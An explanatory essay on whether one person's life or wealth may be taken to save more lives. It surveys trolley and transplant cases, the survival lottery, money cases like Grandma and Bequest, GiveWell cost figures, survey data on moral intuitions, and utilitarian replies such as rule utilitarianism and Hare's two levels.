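# Whether one person's wealth or life may be taken to save more lives

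## Utilitarianism, rights and the question between them

Utilitarianism is the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total welfare, counting everyone's welfare equally. Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick gave the theory its classic form in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. It is appealing because people's lives matter, and no one's life matters more than anyone else's. But it also seems to permit, and even require, acts that most people find appalling. Total welfare might well rise if a surgeon killed one healthy patient and used the organs to save five others, or if a thief emptied a rich person's bank account and spent the money on saving children. The usual objection is that the patient and the rich person have rights, and that a gain to other people does not entitle anyone to override them. Judging that objection requires knowing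 exactly what utilitarians claim and what a right is.

### Four claims in one theory

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* separates classic utilitarianism into eleven claims. Most are logically independent, so a person can accept some without the others. Four of them matter to whether one person's wealth or life may be taken to save more lives.

Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends only on its outcome. On this view, breaking a promise is wrong only when it leads to a worse outcome than keeping it. Welfarism is the view that only welfare makes an outcome good. Utilitarians disagree about whether welfare is pleasure, satisfied desires or a longer list of goods, but this makes little difference here, because on any of these accounts five people who live out their lives will normally have more welfare than one.

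Aggregation means adding up gains and losses across different people to decide what to do. Chappell and colleagues write in *Types of Utilitarianism* that a benefit to five people counts five times as much as the same benefit to one. Oddly, this implies that relieving enough people's mild headaches does more good than saving one person's life, though the number of people might have to be enormous. Chappell and colleagues reply that most people already accept trades of this kind. For example, very low speed limits would save lives, but we prefer to drive faster.

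Finally, maximization is the claim that one must do the best act available and that every other act is wrong. Many utilitarians now find this too crude. Suppose Sophie could save nobody, save 999 people at great personal sacrifice, or save 1,000 at a still greater sacrifice. A strict maximizer has to call saving 999 people wrong, just like saving nobody. "Satisficing" utilitarians instead call an act right if it produces enough welfare. "Scalar" utilitarians don't classify acts as right or wrong and only rank them from better to worse.

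### Which claim the taking cases attack

Giving up maximization does not help utilitarians much. A scalar utilitarian need not say that the surgeon does wrong by sparing the healthy patient, but must still rank killing the patient as the better act, which is what people object to.

Giving up aggregation would block the conclusion, because nobody could then weigh five people's combined gains against one person's loss. But it would also remove the most obvious reason for sending a lifeboat to five drowning swimmers instead of one. A more modest restriction, such as refusing to let any number of headaches outweigh a death, does not affect the surgeon's case, where lives are at stake on both sides. Where the victim would lose only money, the restriction even favours taking it.

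A consequentialist who rejects welfarism could hold that killing is bad in itself, over and above the death it causes, and so bad that one killing outweighs five deaths from disease. The surgeon should then leave the healthy patient alone. But suppose the five are dying because someone tried to murder them. If the surgeon operates, there will be fewer killings as well as fewer deaths, yet most people still think that she may not operate. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson makes the same point in *Some Ruminations on Rights* (1977) with a villain who threatens to kill five people unless you kill Charles. You should kill Charles if only lives count, and also if breaches of rights count, because one breach is fewer than five. Thomson thinks it plain that you may not. Counting breaches of rights as part of what makes an outcome bad therefore fails to protect Charles, so long as the agent's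 task is to bring about the best outcome.

The critics are therefore targeting consequentialism itself, or at least agent-neutrality, the assumption that an outcome has the same value from everyone's point of view. Some consequentialists give up only this assumption. They let the surgeon rank a world in which she kills one person below a world in which somebody else kills five, while a bystander may rank the two the other way round. This concedes a good deal to the critics, since it now matters to the surgeon that the killing would be hers. It also runs into trouble if she wounded the five herself. She will then have killed five people unless she kills a sixth to save them, so killing the sixth improves the outcome even from her own point of view. Critics still think it wrong, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry acknowledges that many people will find the intuition less clear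 here.

### Claims and duties

A right, as the term is used here, is a claim with a matching duty. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld set out the idea in 1913, and Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, states it exactly. You have a claim against your neighbour that she stay off your land if and only if she has a duty toward you that she fulfils if and only if she stays off it. Because the duty is toward you, if she tramples your garden for no good reason, she wrongs you in particular as well as breaking a rule.

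A defensive right, which philosophers often call a negative right, is a person's claim that others not harm, use or take their body, life or property. The speaker in the Carnegie Council's *How Rights Move* (2009) put such rights at the centre of morality: rights against killing, assault, torture and arbitrary detention, and a right to possess and enjoy one's property. He held that people have these rights whether or not the law recognises them. Thomson uses her right that you not break her nose to show what normally follows from such a right. You ought not to break it, she may defend herself if you try, and you ought to pay her medical bills if you succeed. *Rights, Reciprocity and Resource Wars* goes further, arguing that people may, under certain conditions, use lethal force to enforce their rights against harm.

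A right to aid is a claim that others help. Alm (2022), in *Positive Rights*, studies the simplest cases, where one person is in dire need and exactly one other person can rescue them, often with little sacrifice. Philosophers disagree about how far such rights extend. Thomson points out that we ought to do many things that nobody has a right to have us do. If the person beside you at a lecture breaks a pencil and you have plenty, you ought to lend one, but your neighbour has no right to it. She allows that this may be different when someone needs something to stay alive. It can also be unclear who has the duty to help. Everyone can fulfil the duty not to assault you by leaving you alone, but if no institution has assigned the job of providing your medical care, it is unclear which of several billion people must do it.

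The two kinds of right are not perfectly distinct. Protecting people from assault takes police and courts, which may cost more than welfare payments, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) includes the argument that aid can be as morally urgent as protection. If the five dying patients have a right to aid as strong as the healthy patient's right to life, then their rights conflict, and the fact that the healthy patient has a right is not enough to settle what the surgeon should do.

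### Infringing a right without violating it

Suppose that a child will die without a certain drug. The only supply that anyone can get in time is yours, and you keep it in a locked box on your back porch. You are out of town, and nobody can reach you to ask. In the 1977 article Thomson judges that strangers may break open the box and give the child the drug, even though you have a right that nobody break into your box or give away your drug without your consent. In Thomson's terms, to infringe a right is to act against it, and to violate a right is to infringe it without justification. The strangers therefore infringe your property rights but do not violate them.

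One could instead say that the strangers act wrongly and we merely excuse them because a child's life was at stake. But we usually excuse wrongs committed in panic, in ignorance or under provocation, and these strangers may have broken the lock calmly, after weighing everything that mattered. Thomson adds that a bystander could not truthfully tell them, "You ought not go ahead."

Or perhaps your right never covered this situation, and you only ever had a right that nobody take the drug unless a child needs it to live. Philosophers call this view specificationism. It is attractive because rights, once fully spelled out, never conflict or give way. Thomson's main reply is that the strangers must afterwards at least offer to pay part of the cost of the box and the drug, and it is hard to see why they would owe you this if you had no right that they keep out. Another objection is that nobody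 could write out every exception to even the simplest right. A third is that if we can state a right only after deciding who should win the dispute, the right can't help us decide it. Specificationists have answers to these objections, and the debate continues.

Thomson thinks the strangers need to repay only part of your loss, enough that you and each of them bear an equal share of the cost of saving the child.

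All this depends on what the strangers take. If they could save the child only by killing you, they would have to let the child die. Thomson calls your right not to be killed much more "stringent" than your right over the box, meaning that it takes more to override it. She does not claim to have a scale for stringency, and she is not sure that each right has a fixed degree of it, since the same right might be stronger or weaker in different circumstances.

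### Constraints and options

Deontology is the family of moral theories on which some acts are wrong regardless of their results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) introduces it through the criticisms that consequentialism permits too much and demands too much. Deontologists answer each criticism by qualifying the instruction to do the most good.

The answer to the first complaint is a constraint, which Robert Nozick calls a "side-constraint". A constraint limits what one may do in pursuit of any goal, even the goal of reducing the number of forbidden acts. This is why Thomson's villain cannot make it right to kill Charles. Constraints and defensive rights are closely related. The surgeon's constraint against killing and the patient's claim that she not kill him are often two descriptions of the same fact. Deontologists disagree about which comes first.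 Some start from the agent and the wrong she would do, and others start from the victim.

An option is a permission not to do the most good. Shelly Kagan explains in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* that without options, there is no limit to what morality can require a person to give up. It would then be wrong to buy a $100 pair of shoes if you could wear your old, dirty ones and send the money to a charity that would save a life with it. Most people think that giving the money would be admirable but that keeping it is allowed. Kagan rejects both the common belief that there are limits to required sacrifice and the common belief that some acts are wrong even when they promote the overall good. He summarises his book-length argument against them in his *Précis of The limits of morality* (1991).

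Having an option to keep one's money means only that one has no duty to give it away, which does not make it wrong for others to take it. Thomson, following Hohfeld, holds that lacking a duty does not by itself give a person a claim against others. A rich woman might do no wrong by refusing to donate, while a stranger also does no wrong by taking her money. Showing that the stranger acts wrongly requires a constraint on taking, and so a defensive right over the money. One can accept options and still doubt that constraints protect wealth as firmly as they protect life.

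### The question

The question, then, is this: when a defensive right stands between an agent and a larger total of welfare, which prevails, and why?

Thomson distinguishes two answers. According to what she calls the Central Utilitarian Idea, one ought to do a thing if and only if doing it would bring about more good than not doing it, even if only a little more. According to the Tradeoff Idea, one may infringe a claim if and only if doing so would bring about "sufficiently much more good" than respecting it. The Tradeoff Idea is weaker because a small gain is not enough to justify infringing a claim, and even a large gain permits the infringement without requiring it. Thomson calls this idea plausible at first sight and leaves open how much is "sufficiently much". A stricter deontologist would reject both ideas and hold that certain rights prevail however much good is at stake.

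The harder part is explaining why. A utilitarian can say that each of the five matters as much as the one. Someone who sides with the one person's right has to explain what about that person stops the larger number from deciding the matter, and why the same consideration carried so little weight when a locked box was at risk.

None of this arises when the agent is only deciding whom to help. Suppose that the drug on the porch is your own, you are at home, and you have promised it to nobody. One child needs the whole supply, and five others could each survive on a fifth of it. If you give it to the five, the other child dies, but you have not killed her or taken anything from her. Choices among charities are often like this. Utilitarians who must act under uncertainty multiply the number of lives by the chance of saving them, so a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people (100 lives on average)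 is better than a 50 per cent chance of saving 150 (75 on average), as Chappell and colleagues calculate. A deontologist can reach the same answer, because helping the larger number here violates no one's defensive right. People who think that the number of lives saved should guide giving have not thereby agreed that it can justify taking, which needs a separate argument.

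## The thought experiments: organs, lives and money

Philosophers argue about taking from one person to save others mostly through short invented cases. Each case is set up so that taking does more good than holding back, which leaves the question of whether taking is still wrong. The famous cases are about people's bodies, and fewer are about money, although the numbers in the money cases are far larger.

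### The driver, the judge and the gas

In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), the British philosopher Philippa Foot compares two emergencies. In one, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track to another. Five men are working on the first track and one man on the second, and anyone on the track the tram enters will die. In the other, a mob will kill five hostages unless a judge produces the culprit for a crime. Nobody knows who did it, so the judge can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In both cases one person would die instead of five, but Foot expects us to say that the driver should steer towards the one man and to be appalled at the framing.

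She also compares two medical cases. Doctors with one large dose of a scarce drug will let a patient die if the same dose would save five others. But they will not kill a person for "spare parts", or to make a serum from the body, even if that would save several people.

The doctrine of double effect, which Catholic moralists developed, explains both pairs. It holds that one may sometimes knowingly cause a death that one may not aim at. The judge needs the innocent man dead, and if the hanging fails he must find another way to kill him. The driver would be glad if the man on the track found a foothold and survived. Foot once found this convincing but came to prefer another explanation, which she thought handled the following case better. Five hospital patients will live if the staff manufacture a certain gas, but the process will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient whom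 nobody can move. The staff don't need the sixth patient to die, yet making the gas still seems wrong.

Foot's own explanation is that negative duties, which require people to refrain from such things as "killing or robbing", are generally stricter than positive duties to give aid. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can. The judge and the hospital staff would injure one person to help others. Foot thinks people may not commit murder even to feed their own starving children. She classes robbery with killing but gives no case in which a robbery would save lives. She does not say that the balance of good and evil could never justify an injury, and she leaves open what to do when a great many people are in danger.

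### Transplant, the switch and the footbridge

In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) developed the spare-parts example into the case that philosophers now call Transplant. You are a surgeon whose transplants always work. Five patients will die today unless they get organs: two need a lung each, two need a kidney each, and one needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type comes in for his yearly check-up. You ask him for his organs, and he refuses. Everyone Thomson asked said that you may not cut him up anyway. Shorter versions often omit the young man's refusal, which matters because it rules out the excuse that he might have agreed.

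Thomson also changed who decides in Foot's case of the runaway vehicle. In her version, the driver of a trolley has fainted, and a passer-by can throw a switch to send it away from five workmen and towards one. A passer-by who does nothing lets the five die but kills nobody. If killing one person were always worse than letting five die, the passer-by would have to leave the switch alone, but Thomson thinks he may throw it. The difference between killing and letting die therefore can't by itself explain why the surgeon may not operate.

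In the footbridge case, a very heavy man is leaning over the railing of a bridge above the track, and only his body would stop the trolley before it reached the five people. Everybody Thomson asked said you may not push him.

The verdicts may differ because the surgeon and the pusher use their victims, while the person at the switch does not. Thomson tests for this by imagining that the one person vanishes just before the agent acts. The surgeon could then save nobody, but the person at the switch could still save all five. She then bends the side track so that it loops back towards the five, and only the workman's body will stop the trolley from reaching them. Now the person at the switch needs the workman as much as the surgeon needs the young man. Thomson cannot believe that an extra stretch of track makes a major moral difference, so she concludes that using a person does not explain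 the verdicts.

She proposes instead that one may make something that already threatens five people threaten one person, provided that the means do not infringe a stringent right of that person's. Throwing the switch meets both conditions. Pushing the man off the bridge fails the second, because it infringes his rights whether or not the trolley hits him. The surgeon fails the first, because organ failure threatens the five and the surgeon does not transfer it to the young man. Thomson finds this exemption plausible but admits that it is not clear why it should exist. Kamm (2024) reports that some philosophers think the Trolley Problem is just the problem of explaining the contrast between the switch case and Transplant. Anyone who thinks that numbers can never justify killing an innocent person must either explain why throwing the switch is permissible or deny that it is.

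### A lottery for organs

In *The Survival Lottery* (1975), John Harris imagines two dying patients who dispute their doctors' refusal to kill a healthy person to save them. Y needs a heart and Z needs lungs, and killing A would save them both. The doctors say they must not kill the innocent. Y and Z agree, but say that they are innocent too, and that A has done nothing better than they have and was only luckier with his organs. They argue that a rule protecting A while they die merely ranks lucky people's lives above unlucky people's.

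Y and Z accept that doctors should not snatch passers-by off the street, since this would cause terror and give doctors far too much power. They propose instead that everyone receive a number. Whenever transplants could save two or more dying patients and natural deaths have supplied no suitable organs, a computer would pick a suitable donor at random, and doctors would kill that person. If 1,000 people a year would otherwise die for lack of organs and each donor saved two of them, the lottery would kill 500 people and save 1,000, so everyone's chance of reaching old age would rise. In a society with such a lottery, people might regard a man who fled when his number came up as a murderer.

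Harris argues that the risk of being selected might be smaller than the risk of dying on the roads, which most of us tolerate calmly. Y and Z reject the proposal to take organs only from people who are already dying. They reply that this would treat the sick as a class whose lives matter less, and that the sick will no longer be "dying anyway" once the lottery exists. They do agree to exclude patients who brought their illness on themselves. In *Utility and the Survival Lottery* (1977), Peter Singer points out that under the lottery people could eat what they liked and collect a new heart when the old one failed. Their worn-out organs would probably excuse them from the draw, so the burden of donating would fall on those who had looked after themselves. The exclusion is meant to prevent this, but Harris concedes that it would often be agonizingly hard to decide who was to blame for an illness.

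J. G. Hanink, quoted in Harris (1978), also objects that Y and Z cannot have A killed without seeking his death, whereas a doctor can fail to save them without seeking theirs. Harris had already answered in the original article that Y and Z only want to use a couple of A's organs and would gladly accept artificial ones instead. Foot had earlier considered a similar excuse, in which explorers trapped behind a fat man stuck in the mouth of a cave claim that they only wanted to blast him out of the way with dynamite and that his death was a side effect. Foot thinks the blast and the death are much too close together for this to be believable, and the same seems true of removing someone's heart.

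Harris thinks the most promising objection to the lottery is that A may defend himself, and he ends by suggesting that perhaps only moral intuition can answer Y and Z. But the lottery still helps identify what is wrong in Transplant. It chooses its victims fairly and improves everyone's chances of survival, so if running it is wrong, the reason is probably that it kills people who have not agreed to die.

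### Killing, stealing and inheriting

Fyodor Dostoevsky had already written a money version in the 1860s. In the translation reproduced in Shmoop's *Crime and Punishment Full Text*, a student in a tavern says that an old pawnbroker is ill, cruel and likely to die soon, and that she intends to leave a monastery money that could save dozens of families from ruin. "One death, and a hundred lives in exchange", he says, "it's simple arithmetic!" An officer asks whether he would kill her himself. The student says of course not, he was only arguing the justice of it. The officer answers that if the student would not do it himself, there is no justice about it.

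In Pawnbroker, the student makes the killing easier to accept by saying that the old woman's life is worth no more than a louse's, but his arithmetic does not depend on that. If a hundred lives outweigh one, they also outweigh the life of a kind and healthy pawnbroker.

J. J. C. Smart (1973), in *Utilitarianism*, uses a case about money to argue for the opposite verdict. You are on a desert island with a dying man, and you promise to give his hoard of gold to the South Australian Jockey Club. Nobody else knows about the promise. After your rescue you give the gold to the Royal Adelaide Hospital, which needs a new X-ray machine. Smart asks whether anyone could deny that you did right without being open to the charge of heartlessness. Many people who object to the killing in Transplant will be less sure about this case. But the owner is dead and the Jockey Club loses only money it never expected,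 so agreeing with Smart does not commit anyone to taking a living person's wealth.

Dan Moller's Grandma case, reprinted in Econlib's *Governing Least* (2019) from his book of the same name, is closer to Dostoevsky. Grandma has tens of thousands of dollars in cash under her mattress. A little nudge would make her fall and probably die, and you could then use the money to save many lives. No one would ever know, and her heirs would otherwise spend it on cars and vacations. In Moller's milder case, Child, you help your son, a careless but well-paid doctor, with his receipts, and you could divert $1,000 of his money to charity without his noticing. Moller complains that utilitarians often tell people to sacrifice their own comforts but rarely tell them to sacrifice other people's.

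Grandma combines a killing with a theft, so it is hard to know how much of our horror is a response to each. Bequest, a variation that does not come from the published literature, involves a killing without a theft. A healthy, rich widow has made a will leaving everything to a charity that protects children from malaria, but tomorrow she will sign a new will in favour of a nephew who will waste the money. If someone secretly poisons her tonight, the charity inherits. The killer takes none of her property, since her own valid will sends the money to the charity. Without the nephew, the charity would eventually inherit anyway, and the murder would only bring the gift forward. In Peter Unger's Account, by contrast, someone secretly moves a billionaire's money to a charity that saves children and leaves the billionaire unhurt.

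### What a fortune buys in lives

The charity evaluator GiveWell (2021) estimates the cost of saving a life through the charities it recommends. In its November 2025 update, the figures, averaged over grants from 2022 to 2024, are $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for malaria medicine, $4,500 for payments that encourage childhood vaccination and $5,500 for malaria nets. At those prices, one million dollars would save about 180 to 290 lives.

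Simple multiplication suggests that one billion dollars would save 180,000 to 290,000 lives, but this is probably too high, because the cheapest opportunities would run out. GiveWell gives the example of an imaginary net programme that spends its first $1 million in the areas with most malaria, where saving a life costs $5,000, and its next $2 million in areas with less malaria, where it costs $8,000. GiveWell directed $427 million to charities in 2025 and expects to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026, so another billion could roughly double a year's grants. If the average cost per life rose to $11,000, twice the highest of the four figures, the billion would still save about 90,000 people.

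In Transplant, the surgeon kills one person and saves five. Saving five people through GiveWell's charities costs $17,500 to $27,500. If the widow in Bequest leaves one million dollars, her killer saves as many people as 36 to 57 such surgeons while killing only one. Saving Dostoevsky's hundred lives would cost $350,000 to $550,000. The $1,000 in Child would save about a quarter of a life on average, without killing anyone. Anyone who objects to Transplant only because five is too few will find these cases much harder to reject.

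GiveWell calls its cost-effectiveness numbers "extremely rough" and warns against taking them literally. But even if saving a life costs ten times what GiveWell estimates, the widow's million would still save at least 18 people.

### What differs between the cases

Four things vary between the cases besides the number of lives.

| Case | What the agent takes | Does the plan need the death? | Position of trust | Beneficiaries |
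|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant | Organs and life | It needs organs he can't live without | Surgeon and patient | Five known patients |
| Switch | Life | No | None | Five known workmen |
| Footbridge | Life | It needs his body on the track | None | Five known workmen |
| Survival lottery | Organs and life | It needs organs the donor can't live without | Doctors under a public scheme | Known patients |
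| Pawnbroker | Life and money | No, theft might be enough | None | Unknown families |
| Smart's promise | A dead man's gold | Nobody is killed | Promise to a dying man | Unknown patients |
| Bequest | Life | Yes | None | Unknown children |

The surgeon in Transplant could take much less from the young man. Two of the patients need only one kidney each, and a healthy person can live with one, so removing a single kidney by force would save a life without ending one. Thomson imagines taking something smaller still. In her example, throwing the trolley switch requires a sharp tool, and the only one within reach is a nail file belonging to the workman on the side track. She does not find it obvious that the passer-by may take the file, given what he is about to do to its owner, but she concedes the point to those who do. Her reason is that the right over the file is trivial, while the right not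 to be toppled off a bridge is stringent. The right to a large fortune is much harder to place between the two.

In Bequest the killer aims at the death more clearly than the surgeon does. Y and Z could say that they would gladly accept artificial organs, but a will pays out only when somebody dies. Yet Thomson's vanishing test oddly implies that the killer does not use the widow at all and that she is merely in the way, since the charity would still inherit if she vanished for good just before the poisoning. The pawnbroker is also mainly an obstacle, since a thief could take her money more easily if she were not there. If killing is as wrong in these cases as in Transplant, the reason it is wrong must cover removing people as well as using them.

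Some of the horror at the surgeon's act may come from her special duties to her patient. Thomson describes a mayor who has put picnic tables on a disused side track and promised that no trolley will ever turn on to it. A convalescent is having lunch there when a trolley heads for five workmen on the main line, and the mayor is next to the switch. Thomson thinks it plain that the mayor may not throw it, because the man relied on the promise, though to her surprise some people disagree. Trust can therefore strengthen a person's protection, but it does not seem to be the source of that protection. Foot found that people were still horrified when she replaced the judge with a private individual who kills an innocent person and passes him off as the criminal. Bequest also involves no betrayal of trust, unless the killer is the widow's nurse or accountant.

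The surgeon knows her five patients by name, but nobody can say which children the widow's money would save, even afterwards, because GiveWell estimates how many fewer will die in a large population. For a utilitarian, this matters only for how certain the benefit is. Elizabeth Anscombe's reply to Foot's essay casts doubt on the idea that the five patients would have a stronger complaint than the unnamed children if nobody saved them. She argues that a doctor who gives the whole supply of the scarce drug to one patient wrongs none of the five others, because none of them can say that the doctor owed him the drug. If those five have no claim to the drug, the surgeon's patients hardly have a claim to another patient's organs.

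### Why nobody ever finds out

Grandma, Child, Bequest, Account and Smart's promise all stipulate secrecy, and so do some versions of Transplant. Without it, a utilitarian could condemn the surgeon without appealing to the young man's rights, because news of the operation would frighten people away from hospitals and more than five might die as a result. The version of Transplant in Crooked Timber's *Counterintuitive intuitions* therefore adds that the recipients will recover fully, that the source of the organs will stay secret, that nobody will catch or punish the doctor, and that the doctor knows all this with high probability. With these additions the operation appears to maximize welfare, and anyone who still thinks it wrong must have some other reason.

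Smart's wartime example shows how much secrecy can change a utilitarian's answer. The British government has asked households to keep their rooms no warmer than 50°F to save fuel. A Frenchman living in England reasons that almost everyone else will comply, so heating his home to 70°F will do no harm. Smart accepts that the Frenchman ought to turn up the heating if he can keep it secret, and that people ought to condemn and punish him if they find out. Similarly, Smart points out that in the desert island case, a broken promise nobody knows about cannot weaken general confidence in promises.

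Other stipulations rule out other ways to avoid the dilemma. The young man's organs are the only ones available today, so the surgeon cannot wait for a donor who has already died. Grandma's heirs will waste her money, so leaving her alone would do no good to weigh against the lives saved.

One can refuse to accept the stipulations in these cases, since real killers are rarely so certain. The forum post *Why It's Bad to Kill Grandma* defends utilitarianism without relying on this objection, because even an unlikely situation could arise. It argues that nobody wants to live in a world where people kill their grandmothers, but concedes that, with enough stipulations, a utilitarian has to approve of the killing. Raskolnikov, the former student who overhears the conversation in the tavern, has no such guarantees. After he kills the pawnbroker, her half-sister walks in, so he kills her too. He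 hides the stolen money under a stone and spends none of it on the poor.

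## How many share the verdicts, and how utilitarians answer

Everyone Thomson asked condemned both the surgeon in Transplant and the person who pushes the heavy man, but her polling was informal. Better evidence about the footbridge case now shows that a clear majority of philosophers oppose pushing, but that there is no agreement on the moral theory behind that verdict.

### What philosophers think

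In autumn 2020 the organisers of the PhilPapers survey invited 7,685 academic philosophers to take part, and 1,785 (23 per cent) finished. One question asked whether you ought to push a man off a bridge to save five people on the track below. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 56 per cent of the 1,740 who answered accepted or leaned towards not pushing, and 22 per cent accepted or leaned towards pushing. Most of the rest chose neither, for example because they were undecided. On the ordinary trolley problem, 63 per cent of 1,736 philosophers would throw the switch and 13 per cent would not.

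There was no majority when the question was about theories. Of 1,741 philosophers, 32 per cent favoured deontology, 31 per cent consequentialism and 37 per cent virtue ethics, which starts from good character instead of rules or results. Respondents could choose more than one, and many did. If we count only those who chose a single theory, the figures are 20, 21 and 25 per cent. Consequentialism is therefore about as popular as deontology, although many consequentialists are not utilitarians.

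In the survey, 532 philosophers favoured consequentialism but only 382 favoured pushing, so at least 150 of the consequentialists did not choose to push. They may hold a version of the theory that forbids it, or they may be unsure what their theory implies.

The survey did not ask about Transplant or about taking wealth. The footbridge case is a reasonable guide to Transplant, since in both the agent kills one person to use his body, but we can only guess whether the majority would be larger. On the closest questions to taking wealth, which were political, 44 per cent favoured egalitarianism and 13 per cent libertarianism, the view that usually protects property most firmly. But someone can want the state to tax billionaires heavily without thinking that a private person may secretly empty a billionaire's account.

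Those who answered were mostly analytic philosophers, and all of them either worked in English-speaking countries or published in English. Correcting for gender and specialism moved the footbridge figures by less than two points, but this does not account for other differences between those who answered and the 77 per cent who did not. Among philosophers who answered in both 2009 and 2020, the share who would throw the switch fell from 75 to 67 per cent.

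### What everybody else thinks

Other people seem much more willing than philosophers to push the man. For *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues used a website they had built to study the ethics of self-driving cars. Visitors could also choose a "Classic" mode, which presented the switch, Thomson's loop and the footbridge in random order. For each case they chose what a man standing nearby should do. About 70,000 people in 42 countries answered all three.

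Averaged over countries, 81 per cent of respondents would sacrifice the one person in the switch case, 72 per cent in the loop and 51 per cent on the footbridge. The order was the same in every country. The small drop between the switch and the loop fits Thomson's view that the extra track makes no major moral difference, even though in the loop the man's body has to stop the trolley.

These participants had found a popular website and chosen to play, and Awad and colleagues estimate that a third of them were young, college-educated men. The site also offered only two answers per case, while the philosophers could decline both. But among philosophers who took a side, only 28 per cent would push.

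Other studies confirm the order of the cases but find different levels of approval. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, a second large study found more support for sacrifice in the switch case than in the footbridge case in all 45 countries it covered. The review also describes a study in which indigenous people in a remote valley in Papua were less inclined than Canadians to sacrifice one person for several. *Small-scale utilitarianism*, however, found high acceptance in a farming population in Nicaragua. Acceptance is generally lower in Eastern countries than in Western ones.

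Awad and colleagues suggest an explanation for some of this variation. In societies where friends are hard to replace, fewer people endorsed sacrifice in all three cases. Earlier experiments had found that people trust someone less if he approves of such sacrifices, so it may be wiser to disapprove in those societies. If so, the answers partly measure which opinions are safe to hold, and that would weaken them as evidence about what is right.

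### Pushing the man does not make someone a utilitarian

Utilitarianism departs from ordinary morality in two ways. It permits harming innocent people for the greater good, and it requires us to care about strangers as much as about our families and ourselves. In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) call the first "instrumental harm" and the second "impartial beneficence". They built a questionnaire to measure the two separately. They began with 94 statements, asked eleven moral philosophers, including Singer and Kagan, to review them, and then tested 77 of them on 960 people recruited online.

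The final questionnaire has nine statements, and respondents rate how far they agree with each. *Moral responses to the COVID-19 crisis*, a later study that used it, gives their wording. One of the four statements on instrumental harm is that you may torture an innocent person if this is necessary to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds. One of the five on impartial beneficence is that you must give up your own leg if that is the only way to save another person's life in an emergency.

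Among ordinary people, concern for distant strangers and approval of instrumental harm were independent. Those who cared most about distant strangers tended to have more empathy, and people with more empathy were less willing to approve of instrumental harm. Approval of instrumental harm was associated with mild psychopathic traits. The two attitudes were closely associated only among moral philosophers, presumably because philosophers try to make their views consistent.

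So we cannot count the 51 per cent who would push the man as supporters of utilitarianism, and people who give generously to foreign charities may be horrified by Transplant. Kahane and colleagues also cite a study in which people who would sacrifice one person to save several were no more likely than others to approve of useful lies. Willingness to kill in an emergency is therefore little evidence of willingness to break other rules, and we should not assume that people who would push the man would also steal for charity.

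The majority against pushing is still large enough, among philosophers at least, for utilitarians to owe it an answer. They have five.

### Denying that the killing would do the most good

A utilitarian can agree that the surgeon must not operate, because news of the operation would frighten people away from hospitals. Philosophers usually stipulate that the operation would stay secret, but this doesn't justify operating, since the surgeon has to act on the evidence she has.

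Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the story gets out, and that 5,000 people would then die because they avoided doctors. The expected loss is five lives, while the operation saves a net four. The surgeon should also ask how often people who decided that a murder would be for the best turned out to be right. Hers may be the rare killing that does no further damage, but she has no good reason to believe it, so operating would be reckless. Opponents of fraud for charity often reason the same way.

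John Quiggin, an economist writing on Crooked Timber, argues that there is a better plan than killing the healthy man. The five patients could agree to draw lots, and the loser, who was going to die anyway, would supply organs to the other four. Five people still survive, including the healthy man, and the person who dies will have agreed to the risk. As one reader points out, this works only if the five can use each other's organs, and the fact that the healthy man matches all of them doesn't guarantee that. Anyone who wants to keep the dilemma can stipulate that the patients don't match one another.

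The argument from risk is convincing as advice to real surgeons, but it gets weaker as the number of lives that could be saved grows. The poisoner in Bequest saves roughly 180 to 290 people with the widow's million dollars, and an expected loss of five lives is far too small to outweigh that. A utilitarian can reply that a murder linked to a malaria charity might cost the charity far more than a million dollars in lost donations, which may well be true. But then the widow's safety depends on how much publicity her death would attract.

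Most critics object to the argument from risk itself more than to any particular estimate of the risks. They think the surgeon wrongs the young man, whereas the argument concerns other patients who might become frightened. It explains why the killing is almost always unwise, but it would give the surgeon no reason to stop if the risks really were absent.

### Rules, and two levels of moral thinking

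Rule utilitarians can condemn the surgeon even if her secret really is safe. They hold that an act is wrong, whatever its own results, if it breaks the rules that would do the most good if people generally accepted them. The philosopher Brad Hooker, the best-known recent defender of this approach, imagines teaching a moral code to nearly everyone in each new generation. The best code is the one with the best expected results, counting the effort of teaching it and the anxiety it would cause. A code that let doctors kill patients whenever they judged it useful would make people very anxious, and doctors would often misjudge. So the best code forbids the operation, and the surgeon acts wrongly even when breaking the code would save more people.

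Smart called this "rule worship". If the reason for having a rule is that it does good, it seems odd to keep it when everyone can see that breaking it would do more good. Hooker answers that he accepts rule consequentialism because it fits our firmest moral beliefs better than its rivals do and explains them with a single principle, not because he starts from a duty to do as much good as possible. That answers Smart's charge of inconsistency. But Hooker relies partly on our conviction that killing the patient is wrong, so his theory can't support that conviction against somebody who doubts it.

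Unlike the argument from risk, rule utilitarianism does say that the operation is wrong, but it may give the wrong reason. Suppose that people who grew up with Harris's survival lottery felt no more anxious about it than we do about road accidents, and that it saved hundreds of lives a year. Then the best code might well include the lottery, and a man who fled when his number came up would be acting wrongly. On this view, the young man in Transplant is safe only because most people would hate to live under a code that allowed doctors to kill him. But perhaps they would hate it because doctors have no right to kill them.

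R. M. Hare, a utilitarian philosopher at Oxford, divided moral thinking into two levels. At the critical level, a thinker with unlimited information and no bias, whom Hare calls an archangel, would work out which act has the best results for everyone. We have too little time and information to do this, and we easily persuade ourselves that whatever suits us is best for everyone. So we also need an intuitive level, with a few simple principles learned so thoroughly that breaking them feels terrible. We use critical thinking mainly to choose these principles and to decide what to do when they conflict.

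Hare discusses a hospital case much like Transplant, in which a stranger comes in from the cold and two patients need his organs. He thinks we are right to be horrified, because good doctors need a settled aversion to murder. Our intuitions, he argues, were formed for the world we live in, not for invented cases in which murder is safe and beneficial.

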